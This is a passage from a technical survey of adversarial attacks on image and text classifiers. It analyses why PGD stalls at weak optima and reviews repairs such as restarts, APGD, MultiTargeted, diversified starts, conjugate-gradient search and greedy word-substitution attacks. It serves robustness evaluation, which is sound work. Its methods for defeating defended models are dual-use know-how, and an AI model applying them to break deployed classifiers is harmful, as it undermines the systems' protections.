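In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the breakable images by minimum distortion, the smallest change that causes an error. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum approached the limit. Their explanation is that when the smallest harmful change is barely within the limit, the errors and their basins of attraction probably take up little of the search space.

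The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example. Cutting the limit from 1 to 0.7, just above the smallest harmful change, puts part of the good basin outside the permitted range, so the share of random starts that lead to an error falls from 30% to 21%.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that as many images as possible have a minimum distortion just below the limit. The network would still be vulnerable, but PGD would have trouble finding the adversarial examples.

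Gowal and colleagues examined a handwritten "eight" and a network that had gone through their certified training at $\epsilon = 0.1$. PGD with 10 restarts could not change the label, but a solver found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a "two".

They then plotted the loss on a flat slice through the search space containing both the best PGD result and the solver's answer. They suggest two reasons why PGD fell short. First, the error lay in a corner of the permitted region, and an attack with fixed steps can bounce between the edges without landing in the corner. Second, over much of the region the gradient pointed towards the weaker PGD result.

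Only the second cause is a local optimum in the sense the argument relies on. The first is a step-size problem that smaller steps towards the end of the attack could fix. The slice also shows only two of the image's 784 dimensions, so an uphill path from the PGD result to the error might exist in a direction the plot omits.

### How close gradient attacks come to the smallest change

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested gradient search on a different goal, finding the smallest change that causes an error. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients to reduce the sum of the distance from the original image and a penalty for not yet reaching the chosen wrong class. They then used Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, to check whether a closer error existed. Each check narrowed the range that could contain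 the smallest distance, and they stopped when the range was smaller than 0.001.

Reluplex was slow, so the experiment used a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. The attack tried to turn each of 10 MNIST images into all nine other digits, which made 90 cases per network. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, Reluplex finished 81 cases with a per-pixel measure of distance. The gradient attack's distance averaged 0.211, and the true minimum averaged 0.193. The average reduction per case was 11.6%. The reduction was the same on the ordinary network, but Reluplex finished only 38 cases there.

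The attack did much worse on some inputs than it did on average. In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, and for one digit on the adversarially trained network the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the start of the search, where the gradient led away from the closest adversarial example and towards a worse local minimum.

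They also tried moving the starting point. When they moved it a small step towards the solver's answer, gradient descent reached that answer, but random steps made little difference. A gradient method could therefore find the closest error, but only from starting points that random sampling seldom produced. This is probably the best early evidence that gradient methods end at weak optima, although some of the shortfall may arise because the Carlini-Wagner attack was built for a different measure of distance.

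When the distance limit is fixed, slightly exceeding the minimum distance can make an attack fail completely. Suppose the closest error is at 0.193 and gradient search can only reach one at 0.211, as in the averages above. The attack succeeds with a limit of 0.25 but fails with a limit of 0.20, even though an error exists within that limit. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses occurred in this situation, where the minimum distortion was close to the limit.

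Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, tried to close the gap without an exact solver. Their attack searches the linear regions of a ReLU network, one on-off pattern at a time. It found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by at most 9%. That improvement is similar to the average gap measured with Reluplex, but Croce and Hein had no exact solutions to show how much further an attack could go.

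### The dispute over 100,000 random starts

Madry and colleagues argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. According to *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around test images, and the runs ended at distinct local optima with similar losses. If that holds in general, the search space has many local optima, but it matters little to an attacker which one PGD reaches.

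Wang and colleagues answered with a counterexample. They reran both attacks from 100,000 starting points on two MNIST images where PGD had failed and their own interval attack had succeeded. PGD found no error on either image, and its losses clustered between 0 and 1. The interval attack found errors from more than 50,000 of the same starting points, many with much higher losses.

The counterexample shows that similar losses across runs need not be near-optimal. If a strong optimum has a tiny basin, every run may miss it, and the losses will be just as concentrated as if it did not exist. A hundred thousand failed starts show only that successful ones are rare. But Wang's group chose the images because PGD had failed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

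The interval attack uses a small box around the current candidate instead of a single point. It computes two parallel linear bounds, one above and one below the network's output within the box, and takes a step along their shared slope. For example, if the output lies between $2x$ and $2x + 3$ for every input $x$ from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. After several such steps, the attack runs ordinary PGD from the point it has reached.

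The attack depends heavily on the size of the box. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient at 0 points right, towards the weak peak. The relaxed upper limit over the whole range from −1 to 1 slopes the other way, towards the global optimum on the left. With a box half as wide, from −0.5 to 0.5, the slope points right, as the gradient does, and the attack gains nothing. On a real network, a very large box makes the limits too loose to be informative. Wang and colleagues start with a small box and enlarge it, up to half the perturbation limit, until they can no longer rule out an error inside it.

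They also compared success rates on 1,024 test images, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. All three networks were adversarially trained, and the third was a public model that Madry's group released as a challenge to attackers.

| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional (Madry's public model) | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

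These figures are more useful than the two chosen images, and they show large gains. Wang and colleagues overstate the relative improvement over PGD for the second network as 38%. Going from 34.4% to 44.4% is a 29% gain, and 38% is the gain over the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the correction, the average improvement over PGD is 44% or 45%, a little below the 47% in their abstract.

All the attacks had the same running time on the first two networks, which gave PGD about 7,200 iterations on one and 42,000 on the other. Wang and colleagues don't report how many restarts those iterations included. If PGD used them all for a few long runs, it would have wasted most of its time at optima it had already reached.

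The two sides also use "first-order" differently. Wang and colleagues call their attack first-order because it follows a gradient, but that gradient is of bounds on the network's output over a whole box of inputs. An attacker who can only query gradients at single points couldn't compute it. Madry's claim could still hold for that weaker attacker, at least on the two chosen images.

The interval attack and the solver do better than PGD because they use the network's weights to derive information about many points at once, without keeping a population. A score-based evolutionary attack has no access to the weights, so these results show that better optima exist but not that evolution would find them.

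### Searching on-off patterns

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns the exact solver's procedure into an attack called BaB-Attack, which searches the on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead of the pixel values. A full pattern picks out one linear piece of the network, and a solver can find the exact worst image on that piece. A partial pattern covers many pieces, and quick calculations bound how bad the worst image on any of them can be.

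A verifier, a program that tries to prove a network safe, usually splits the region with the worst limit first. This produces a wide, shallow search tree, which suits a proof because the verifier must rule out every region. An attacker needs only one error and has to reach the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU has a fixed state. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a form of beam search:

1. Split every region in the beam on the next $D$ ReLUs, which turns each region into $2^D$ smaller ones.
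2. For each new region $i$, compute a lower limit $b_i$ on the margin between the correct class and the target class. A negative margin means an error.
3. Discard every region whose limit is positive, since it can't contain an error.
4. Keep $K$ of the others, drawn at random with probability proportional to $e^{-T b_i}$, and repeat.

A region with a more negative limit is somewhat more likely to stay in the beam. With the default $T = 0.1$, a region with a limit of −5 is only about 1.5 times as likely to be kept in the first draw as one with a limit of −1. Before the beam reaches the bottom, a mixed-integer solver starts solving the most promising regions, where the beam search has already fixed many of the ReLUs.

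BaB-Attack also keeps a pool of near misses, images that PGD almost turned into errors, and records which ReLUs are on or off for each. One method fixes ReLUs according to patterns that the near misses share and searches over the rest. Another takes a single near miss, frees some of its ReLUs and uses the solver to look for an error nearby. The pool resembles the population in an evolutionary attack because many candidates guide the search together, but BaB-Attack uses an exact solver where a genetic algorithm would use random variation.

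According to Zhang's slides for the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, the group aimed BaB-Attack at images that no verifier could prove safe and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts could break. BaB-Attack broke some of these images. It was also about ten times as fast as a standard mixed-integer solver given the whole problem, and it often found more errors.

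These successes show that PGD can miss real errors even with 500 restarts. They don't show how common such errors are, because the images were chosen because PGD had failed on them. BaB-Attack also takes much more computation than searching the pixels, so it makes most sense after less demanding attacks have failed.

### Why gradient attacks usually succeed on undefended networks

All the large gaps so far come from networks with some form of robust training. On ordinary networks, PGD often leaves no gap. Gowal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, and at a limit of 8/255 PGD raised its error rate from 16.66% to 100%, so no other search could have a higher success rate.

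Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It concerns a ReLU network with a single output, whose sign gives the class, and it makes these assumptions:

- The weights are random, drawn independently from Gaussian distributions centred on zero.
- Every layer is much smaller than the one before. In the limit, the ratio of their sizes goes to zero.
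- The last hidden layer still grows without bound as the input dimension $d$ grows.
- The number of layers stays fixed.

Take any non-zero input $x_0$ and let the attacker follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows, the output changes sign within a distance of

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\lVert x_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

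where $\lVert x_0 \rVert$ is the length of the input as a vector and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If a typical pixel has a magnitude of about 1, then $\lVert x_0 \rVert$ is about $\sqrt{d}$. The required distance then grows no faster than a power of $\ln d$, while the image itself gets longer in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

The proof compares the size of the output with the length of its gradient. When the input is scaled so that $\lVert x_0 \rVert = \sqrt{d}$, the output at $x_0$ is very likely to be at most $\sqrt{\ln d}$ in size. Within a small ball around $x_0$, few ReLUs switch off, so a fixed share of each layer stays on. Because each layer is much narrower than the one before it, the ReLUs that stay on are enough to move the next layer in any direction. The gradient therefore has length at least some constant $c$ throughout the ball. Moving a distance $\sqrt{\ln d}/c$ along it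 changes the output by at least $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which is enough to flip the sign.

This rules out a local optimum anywhere inside the ball, because the gradient always provides a direction in which to improve.

The theorem is much less informative about trained networks. Training changes the weights, and adversarial training changes them specifically to prevent nearby errors. The constant $c$ also shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so the guaranteed distance can become very large. And the theorem concerns whether gradient flow finds an error, so a different search might still find one closer to the input.

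Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks that don't satisfy their assumptions. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and gave every hidden layer 100 units instead of making the layers shrink. They scaled each MNIST image to a length of 28 and attacked 1,000 of them with gradient descent, which found an error within a few units of most images. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, though undefended MNIST networks were already known to be easy to attack.

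### Larger networks

The exact comparisons above date from 2017 to 2022 and use networks that are very small by current standards. Verifiers still rely on branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes as the backbone of advanced tools such as αβ-CROWN, the verifier that now includes BaB-Attack. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the running time depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits next. In the worst case, it still grows exponentially.

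When an exact answer is out of reach, researchers can compare PGD with a provable upper bound on the error rate. Gowal and colleagues did this for a network with 1.8 million hidden units, trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The network's error rate was 84.04% with no attack and 90.88% under PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255. They proved that no attack within that limit could raise it above 93.87%. PGD therefore missed at most about 30% of the correctly classified images that such an attack could make the network misclassify.

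The true share could be much lower, because upper bounds that are quick to compute are often loose. On small networks without certified training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best quick method could guarantee less than half of the true minimum distortion. The gap between an attack's result and a proven bound therefore reflects weakness in both the attack and the proof.

Gowal's group also trained a network of the same kind on PGD perturbations. It was far more accurate, with error rates of 51.52% on unaltered images and 70.03% under PGD, but they had no useful upper limit on its error rate under attack. PGD might therefore have found almost every error within the permitted range or missed a large share of them.

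## Random restarts and other repairs to gradient attacks

When PGD stops at a weak optimum, the simplest remedy is to run it again from a different starting point. Attackers can also change the step size, the loss, how they choose starting points or the direction of each step. The argument's fifth premise is that population-based search beats these repairs, none of which needs a population. Most of the evidence comes from white-box attacks on images, but a score-based attacker can restart a local search too.

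### How many restarts are enough

Let $p$ be the probability that a random starting point leads PGD to an error. A single run fails with probability $1-p$. If the starting points are independent, all $R$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

In the one-dimensional example, the good basin covers 30% of the interval, so $p = 0.3$. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 66% with three runs and 97% with ten. If $p$ is 0.01, the attacker needs 100 runs for a 63% chance and 300 runs for a 95% chance. For any small $p$, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ runs, because the chance that all $R$ runs fail, $(1-p)^R$, is close to $e^{-pR}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

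If all $R$ runs fail, the same formula gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/R$, with 95% confidence. The 100,000 failed starts in the dispute over Madry's claim therefore bound $p$ at about 3 in 100,000 for each image. They don't limit how high the loss could be at a missed optimum, because $p$ depends on the width of the basin and not on the height of the peak. In the one-dimensional example, raising the loss at −1 from 0.6 to 60 would still leave the good basin covering 30% of the interval.

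The formula applies to one image at a time, and averages over many images can mislead. Suppose that half of the breakable images have $p = 0.3$ and the other half have $p = 0.0001$. Ten runs break 48.6% of them and 100 runs break 50.5%. Someone who sees success level off as restarts increase may conclude that the attack has broken nearly all the breakable images, when almost half remain.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD levelled off in this way on four CIFAR-10 networks. A different loss found more errors with the same amount of computation.

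### Step size and the scale of the loss

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They addressed both problems and included the resulting attacks in AutoAttack.

APGD, their version of PGD, chooses its step size as follows:

1. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole box of permitted pixel values.
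2. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum.
3. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not shrink at that check.
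4. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found.

APGD's large early steps can carry it into another basin, but this is not guaranteed. In the one-dimensional example, the first step size is 2. Without momentum, steps of that size go from 0 to 1 and then to −1, the global optimum. With momentum, the second step ends at −0.25, where the slope points right again, and the attack finishes at the weaker peak.

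The second repair is a loss called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −1/4. If a defence multiplies every logit by 1,000, the DLR loss and its gradient stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it does under defensive distillation.

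Croce and Hein tested the two repairs separately and together on 43 defended networks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, and its middle column shows results for the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin between logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adaptive steps lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin or DLR loss lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered more. The effect was much larger for some defences. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time. Margin and DLR perform similarly on average, but on individual networks the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never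 more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, none of which keeps a population of candidates. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, then APGD with the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes. It also runs Square Attack and FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran this ensemble on 49 networks without random components and compared the results with the robust accuracy originally reported for each defence. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

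### One run for each wrong class

Logistic regression with two classes has no false peaks, but a linear model with three classes can have one. Suppose the attacker can change one number $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The logit of class 1 minus that of the correct class is $-0.5 + 0.4\delta$, and for class 2 the difference is $-0.5 - 0.7\delta$. The margin loss is the larger of these two differences. It has a peak of −0.1 at $\delta = 1$, where the model still classifies the input correctly, and a higher peak of 0.2 at $\delta = -1$, where the model chooses class 2.

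PGD on the margin loss moves right from any start above 0 and left from any start below 0. It succeeds only if it moves left, so its chance of success is 50% with one random start and 75% with two. Gowal and colleagues used a similar example to motivate MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD separately on each wrong class's logit difference. In this example, one of those runs always moves left, so MultiTargeted always succeeds within two runs.

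This works for any linear model because the order of the two maximisations makes no difference:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y).$$

Gowal and colleagues prove that if a network is linear within the perturbation limit, one run of gradient ascent for each wrong class finds the global optimum. For a fixed wrong class $t$, the difference $z_t - z_y$ between its logit and that of the correct class $y$ is linear in the input, so gradient ascent over a convex region such as the usual box can't get stuck at a worse local optimum. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes, and PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed.

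Gowal and colleagues found that several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear near the test images. On one such network, trained with a method called TRADES, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 53.07%, compared with 53.70% for tuned PGD with the same number of gradient steps. On ImageNet, a network with denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under plain PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

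Their MNIST network was much less linear, and plain restarts did slightly better than MultiTargeted on it. Croce and Hein's results follow the same pattern. Aiming APGD at nine classes beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points, but did worse on six of nine MNIST networks. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs while the untargeted attack had five.

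### Starting points with different outputs

The chance $p$ in the restart formula depends on how the attacker draws the starting points. PGD usually draws them uniformly from the box, but Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that such points give nearly identical outputs. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the points' logit vectors was 0.38.

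Their repair adds a short phase before each run. The attacker gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1 and takes two gradient steps of size $\epsilon$ that raise the weighted sum of the logits. PGD then starts from the resulting point, and each restart uses new weights. The average distance between the starting points' logits rose to 6.41.

A better way of sampling starting points can greatly reduce the number of restarts needed. If it raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for some image, the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds rises from 18% to 88%.

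Tashiro and colleagues compared ordinary and diversified starts, using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps for each. Diversified starts lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. The first diversified run was sometimes worse than an ordinary one, since a random direction can lead to a poor optimum, but the advantage appeared as the restarts accumulated.

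The diversified starts also lowered accuracy further on all six other defences tested. The largest difference was on a defence that kept 59.69% accuracy under one PGD run, 56.49% under 20 runs, and 39.52% with 20 diversified starts.

Gowal's and Tashiro's groups both attacked two networks that Madry's group had released as public challenges, which allows a direct comparison of their best settings:

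| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Steps per image | MNIST accuracy | Steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD | 44.51% | 180,000 | 88.21% | 1,800,000 |
| MultiTargeted | 44.05% | 180,000 | 88.43% | 1,800,000 |
| PGD with diversified starts | 44.00% | 3,000 | 88.13% | 1,000,000 |

On CIFAR-10, better starting points match MultiTargeted's results with a sixtieth of the steps. On MNIST, every method needs a huge number of steps, and their final results are within 0.3 points of one another. Tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts also beats the interval attack, which had reached 88.42% on the same network and outperformed PGD with weaker settings and fewer restarts.

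### Conjugate-gradient search

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept APGD's rule for the step size and changed the direction of each step. Their attack, ACG, adds a multiple of the previous direction to the current gradient. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the direction, then

$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k s_{k-1}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{-\,g_k \cdot (g_{k-1} - g_k)}{s_{k-1} \cdot (g_{k-1} - g_k)}.$$

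The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of $s_k$ and clips the result to the box. If the gradient has not changed since the last step, the formula would divide by zero, so the attack sets $\beta_k$ to 0 and follows the gradient alone. A negative $\beta_k$ subtracts the old direction. The conjugate-gradient method comes from solving linear equations, where it is guaranteed to find an exact answer in a limited number of steps, but that guarantee does not hold for neural networks.

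ACG moves further than APGD at each step. APGD often steps out of the box, and clipping then returns it to roughly where it was.

Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and APGD on 64 networks from RobustBench, with the same margin loss and five restarts of 100 steps. ACG fooled the network on more images in 63 cases, but the difference exceeded one percentage point in only six. The largest difference was 6.1 points, with accuracy at 50.33% under APGD and 44.23% under ACG. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the networks.

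They also recorded which wrong class scored highest during the search. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, this class changed at least once for 42% of images under ACG and for 1.4% under APGD. ACG finished on a different class from APGD for 96% of the images that only ACG broke. ACG therefore seems to find much of what MultiTargeted finds by trying the classes one at a time. On a network from the defence with the 6.1-point drop, Croce and Hein's nine targeted APGD runs had already reached 41.74%, lower than ACG, but they used 900 steps and ACG used 500.

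In a further experiment on that network, the attack kept the entire gain when it used conjugate directions only until the first halving of the step size and ordinary gradients afterwards. It kept only about a fifth of the gain when it used them in the reverse order. ACG's advantage therefore came from exploring widely at the start rather than from climbing more precisely at the end.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) extends this work with a version that moves farther between successive points.

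### Local optima or a poor loss?

The experiment with diversified starts is the best evidence that these repairs help attackers avoid weak optima. Both attacks used the margin loss, the same number of restarts and the same total number of steps, so a better loss can't explain the drop of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison between ACG and APGD also used the same loss for both, and the typical gain was under one point.

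Changing the loss had larger effects, and the largest came from gradient masking. In a population-based attack that used the same rounded scores, candidates would tie.

Some cases belong to both categories. In the three-class linear example, the false peak at $\delta = 1$ is a genuine local optimum of the margin loss, but it no longer blocks an attacker who aims at class 2. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested a related idea by changing the loss partway through a PGD run. Compared with PGD on one loss, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average accuracy by 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points. A point where one loss has stopped rising may not be a peak of the other, so switching losses can restart a stalled search without a new starting point.

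### Newer attacks

RobustBench still used AutoAttack as its standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Several newer attacks beat AutoAttack or its components, mostly by using better loss functions or choices of target class.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses APGD alone and picks the target classes by assuming that the network is almost linear over medium distances. In its experiments, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more, and it ran five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) measures the margin between probabilities instead of logits, and *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several losses together. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) rescales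 the cross-entropy loss to reduce rounding errors, and reports stronger attacks than those using ordinary cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. The most recent, *SDM* (2026), also reports better results than earlier white-box attacks, with less computation. All of these comparisons come from the papers that proposed the attacks.

Such attacks seem to have little left to gain on networks already tested with AutoAttack. MALT's extra successes amounted to several images, whereas AutoAttack had lowered 13 published figures by more than 10 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut AutoAttack's gradient runs from 100 steps to 40, yet its accuracy figures were only about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed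 Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, so readers can see where a later attack has done better.

Agreement among gradient attacks doesn't prove that they have found every error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that scores each attack against the best result of all the attacks combined. An attack can get a perfect score and still miss errors that all the others miss, and BaB-Attack's successes show that such errors exist.

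## When greedy search fails

PGD relies on small steps, which are possible with a pixel value but not with a word. Most text attackers therefore use some form of greedy search. This search scores each change by its immediate effect, so it can miss a pair of word changes that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

### Three ways to choose the next word

A text's score here is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two classes, the model misclassifies the text once its score passes 0.5. The three searches below follow the descriptions by Yoo and colleagues, in which a search may change each word only once.

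Full greedy search works as follows:

1. Query the model on every text that differs from the current one by a single permitted substitute.
2. Keep the text with the highest score.
3. Repeat from there until the label changes or no permitted change is left.

Greedy search by word importance does most of its ranking in advance:

1. Estimate once how much each word matters, for example by deleting it and recording how far the score moves.
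2. Give the most important word whichever substitute raises the score most.
3. Do the same for the next word in the ranking, and continue until the label changes or the words run out.

Beam search of width $b$ keeps several texts:

1. Try every further single change to each of the texts in the beam.
2. Keep the $b$ results with the highest scores.
3. Repeat until one of them changes the label or no permitted change is left.

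With a width of one, beam search is the same as full greedy search.

For a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, the number of queries grows in proportion to $WT$ for importance ranking, $W^2T$ for full greedy search and $bW^2T$ for beam search with beam width $b$. A text of 20 words with five substitutes each takes at most about 120 queries with importance ranking, 1,050 with full greedy search and 7,700 with a beam width of eight.

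A white-box attacker can rank every substitute from a single gradient by multiplying it by the change in the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) write in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that this assumes the loss is nearly linear and all the other words stay fixed. They think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the attacks usually succeed anyway. Some attackers use the gradient only to shortlist substitutes, then query the model on each resulting text.

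### A pair that greedy search misses

Suppose an attacker may change at most two of three words, A, B and C, and each word has one substitute.

| Words changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.38 |
| B and C | 0.70 |

Greedy search changes A first because 0.30 is the highest score for a single word. It then changes B, since 0.40 is higher than 0.38, and can make no more changes. The score is still below 0.5, so the attack fails even though changing B and C would have worked.

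A beam search of width two keeps A and B after the first round. In the second round it extends both, finds B and C together at 0.70, and succeeds. By then it has tried every permitted text, because the example is so small.

A beam can also miss a pair. If a fourth word, D, scores 0.25 alone and no more than 0.45 with any other word, the beam keeps A and D after the first round. In total, it tries nine of the ten permitted texts, missing only the pair B and C. A beam of width three would find it.

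If the attacker can only add or remove changes, the search can move from A and B together only to A alone or B alone, because a third change would exceed the limit. Both score lower, so the pair is a local optimum. If the attacker can also swap one change for another, replacing A with C raises the score to 0.70, so the pair is no longer a local optimum. The search therefore fails partly because of the scores and partly because it isn't allowed to swap changes.

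Exchanging a changed word for an unchanged one takes extra queries. With five of 20 words changed, there are 75 possible exchanges, and testing them all takes 375 queries if each word has five substitutes. Single exchanges can also miss a pair of words that would work. If the model erred only when C and D were both changed, a search that had changed A and B would have to replace both at once.

Restarts would also work on the three-word example. A greedy search that starts by changing B will change C next, and one that starts with C will change B next, so two of the three possible first words lead to an error. A population-based search could instead combine a candidate that changes B with one that changes C.

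### Diminishing returns

Let $F(S)$ be the score after the attacker changes the set of words $S$. The function $F$ is submodular if, for every set $S$ contained in a larger set $R$ and every word $i$ outside $R$,

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \ \ge\ F(R \cup \{i\}) - F(R).$$

The rule is that a change never adds more to a larger set of changes than to a smaller set within it. The three-word example breaks this rule because changing C adds 0.05 when the text is unaltered but 0.50 after B has changed.

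Greedy search can find the global optimum even when the loss is not submodular. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives an example using logistic regression with cross-entropy loss, in which the attacker can set each of two pixels to −1 or +1. Raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss when the first is low and 1.43 when the first is high, so the loss is not submodular. But the model's weighted sum changes by the same amount in both cases, so the pixels don't interact, and greedy search finds the global optimum. The increasing returns come from the nonlinear function that converts the sum into a loss.

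As with the steep sigmoid earlier, a rescaling that keeps the candidates in the same order doesn't change what greedy search does, so it can't fix the three-word example. In that example, A is a better change than C when either is made alone, but a worse one once B has changed.

### What the guarantee covers

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy search can't do too badly on a submodular function. Suppose the attacker may make at most $K$ changes. If $F$ is submodular, never falls when the attacker adds a change, and is zero for the unaltered input, the set $G$ that greedy search finds satisfies

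$$F(G) \ \ge\ \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^K\right] \max_{|S| \le K} F(S).$$

The factor in brackets is 75% for two changes. It falls as $K$ grows but never drops below $1 - 1/e$, about 63%.

We subtract the original score of 0.10 from every value so that $F$ starts at zero. Greedy search in the three-word example then gains 0.30, only 50% of the best possible gain of 0.60. It can do this badly because the function isn't submodular.

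An attacker needs a score above 0.5, however, and the share of the best score that greedy search guarantees may fall short of that. Suppose a submodular function starts at 0.10 and its best permitted score is 0.70. With two changes, greedy search is guaranteed to reach 0.55, which causes an error. With six or more, the guaranteed score is just under 0.5, so the attack may fail.

Greedy search fails on the scores below even though they are submodular. The score for changing all three words doesn't matter to an attacker who may change only two, but it is included because submodularity is defined over every subset of the words.

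| Words changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.34 |
| B or C | 0.31 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.48 |
| B and C | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.55 |

Here A is the best single change, but its effect partly overlaps with those of B and C, which don't reinforce each other. Greedy search takes A and ends at 0.48, achieving 90% of the best possible gain without causing an error.

An attacker can get a better guarantee by using more queries at the start. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied a search that tries every set of $q$ changes and completes each one greedily. With five changes allowed, ordinary greedy search guarantees 67%, trying every first change guarantees 75%, and trying every first pair guarantees 82%. For $n$ possible changes, the work grows in proportion to $n^{q+1}$.

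They also proved that no algorithm whose work grows at that rate can guarantee more. This includes population-based search, which can't improve on greedy search's worst case unless its number of queries grows faster, though it may still do better on a particular model. The proof also assumes Nemhauser and Wolsey's conditions, that the function is submodular and never falls as the set grows.

### Which text classifiers qualify

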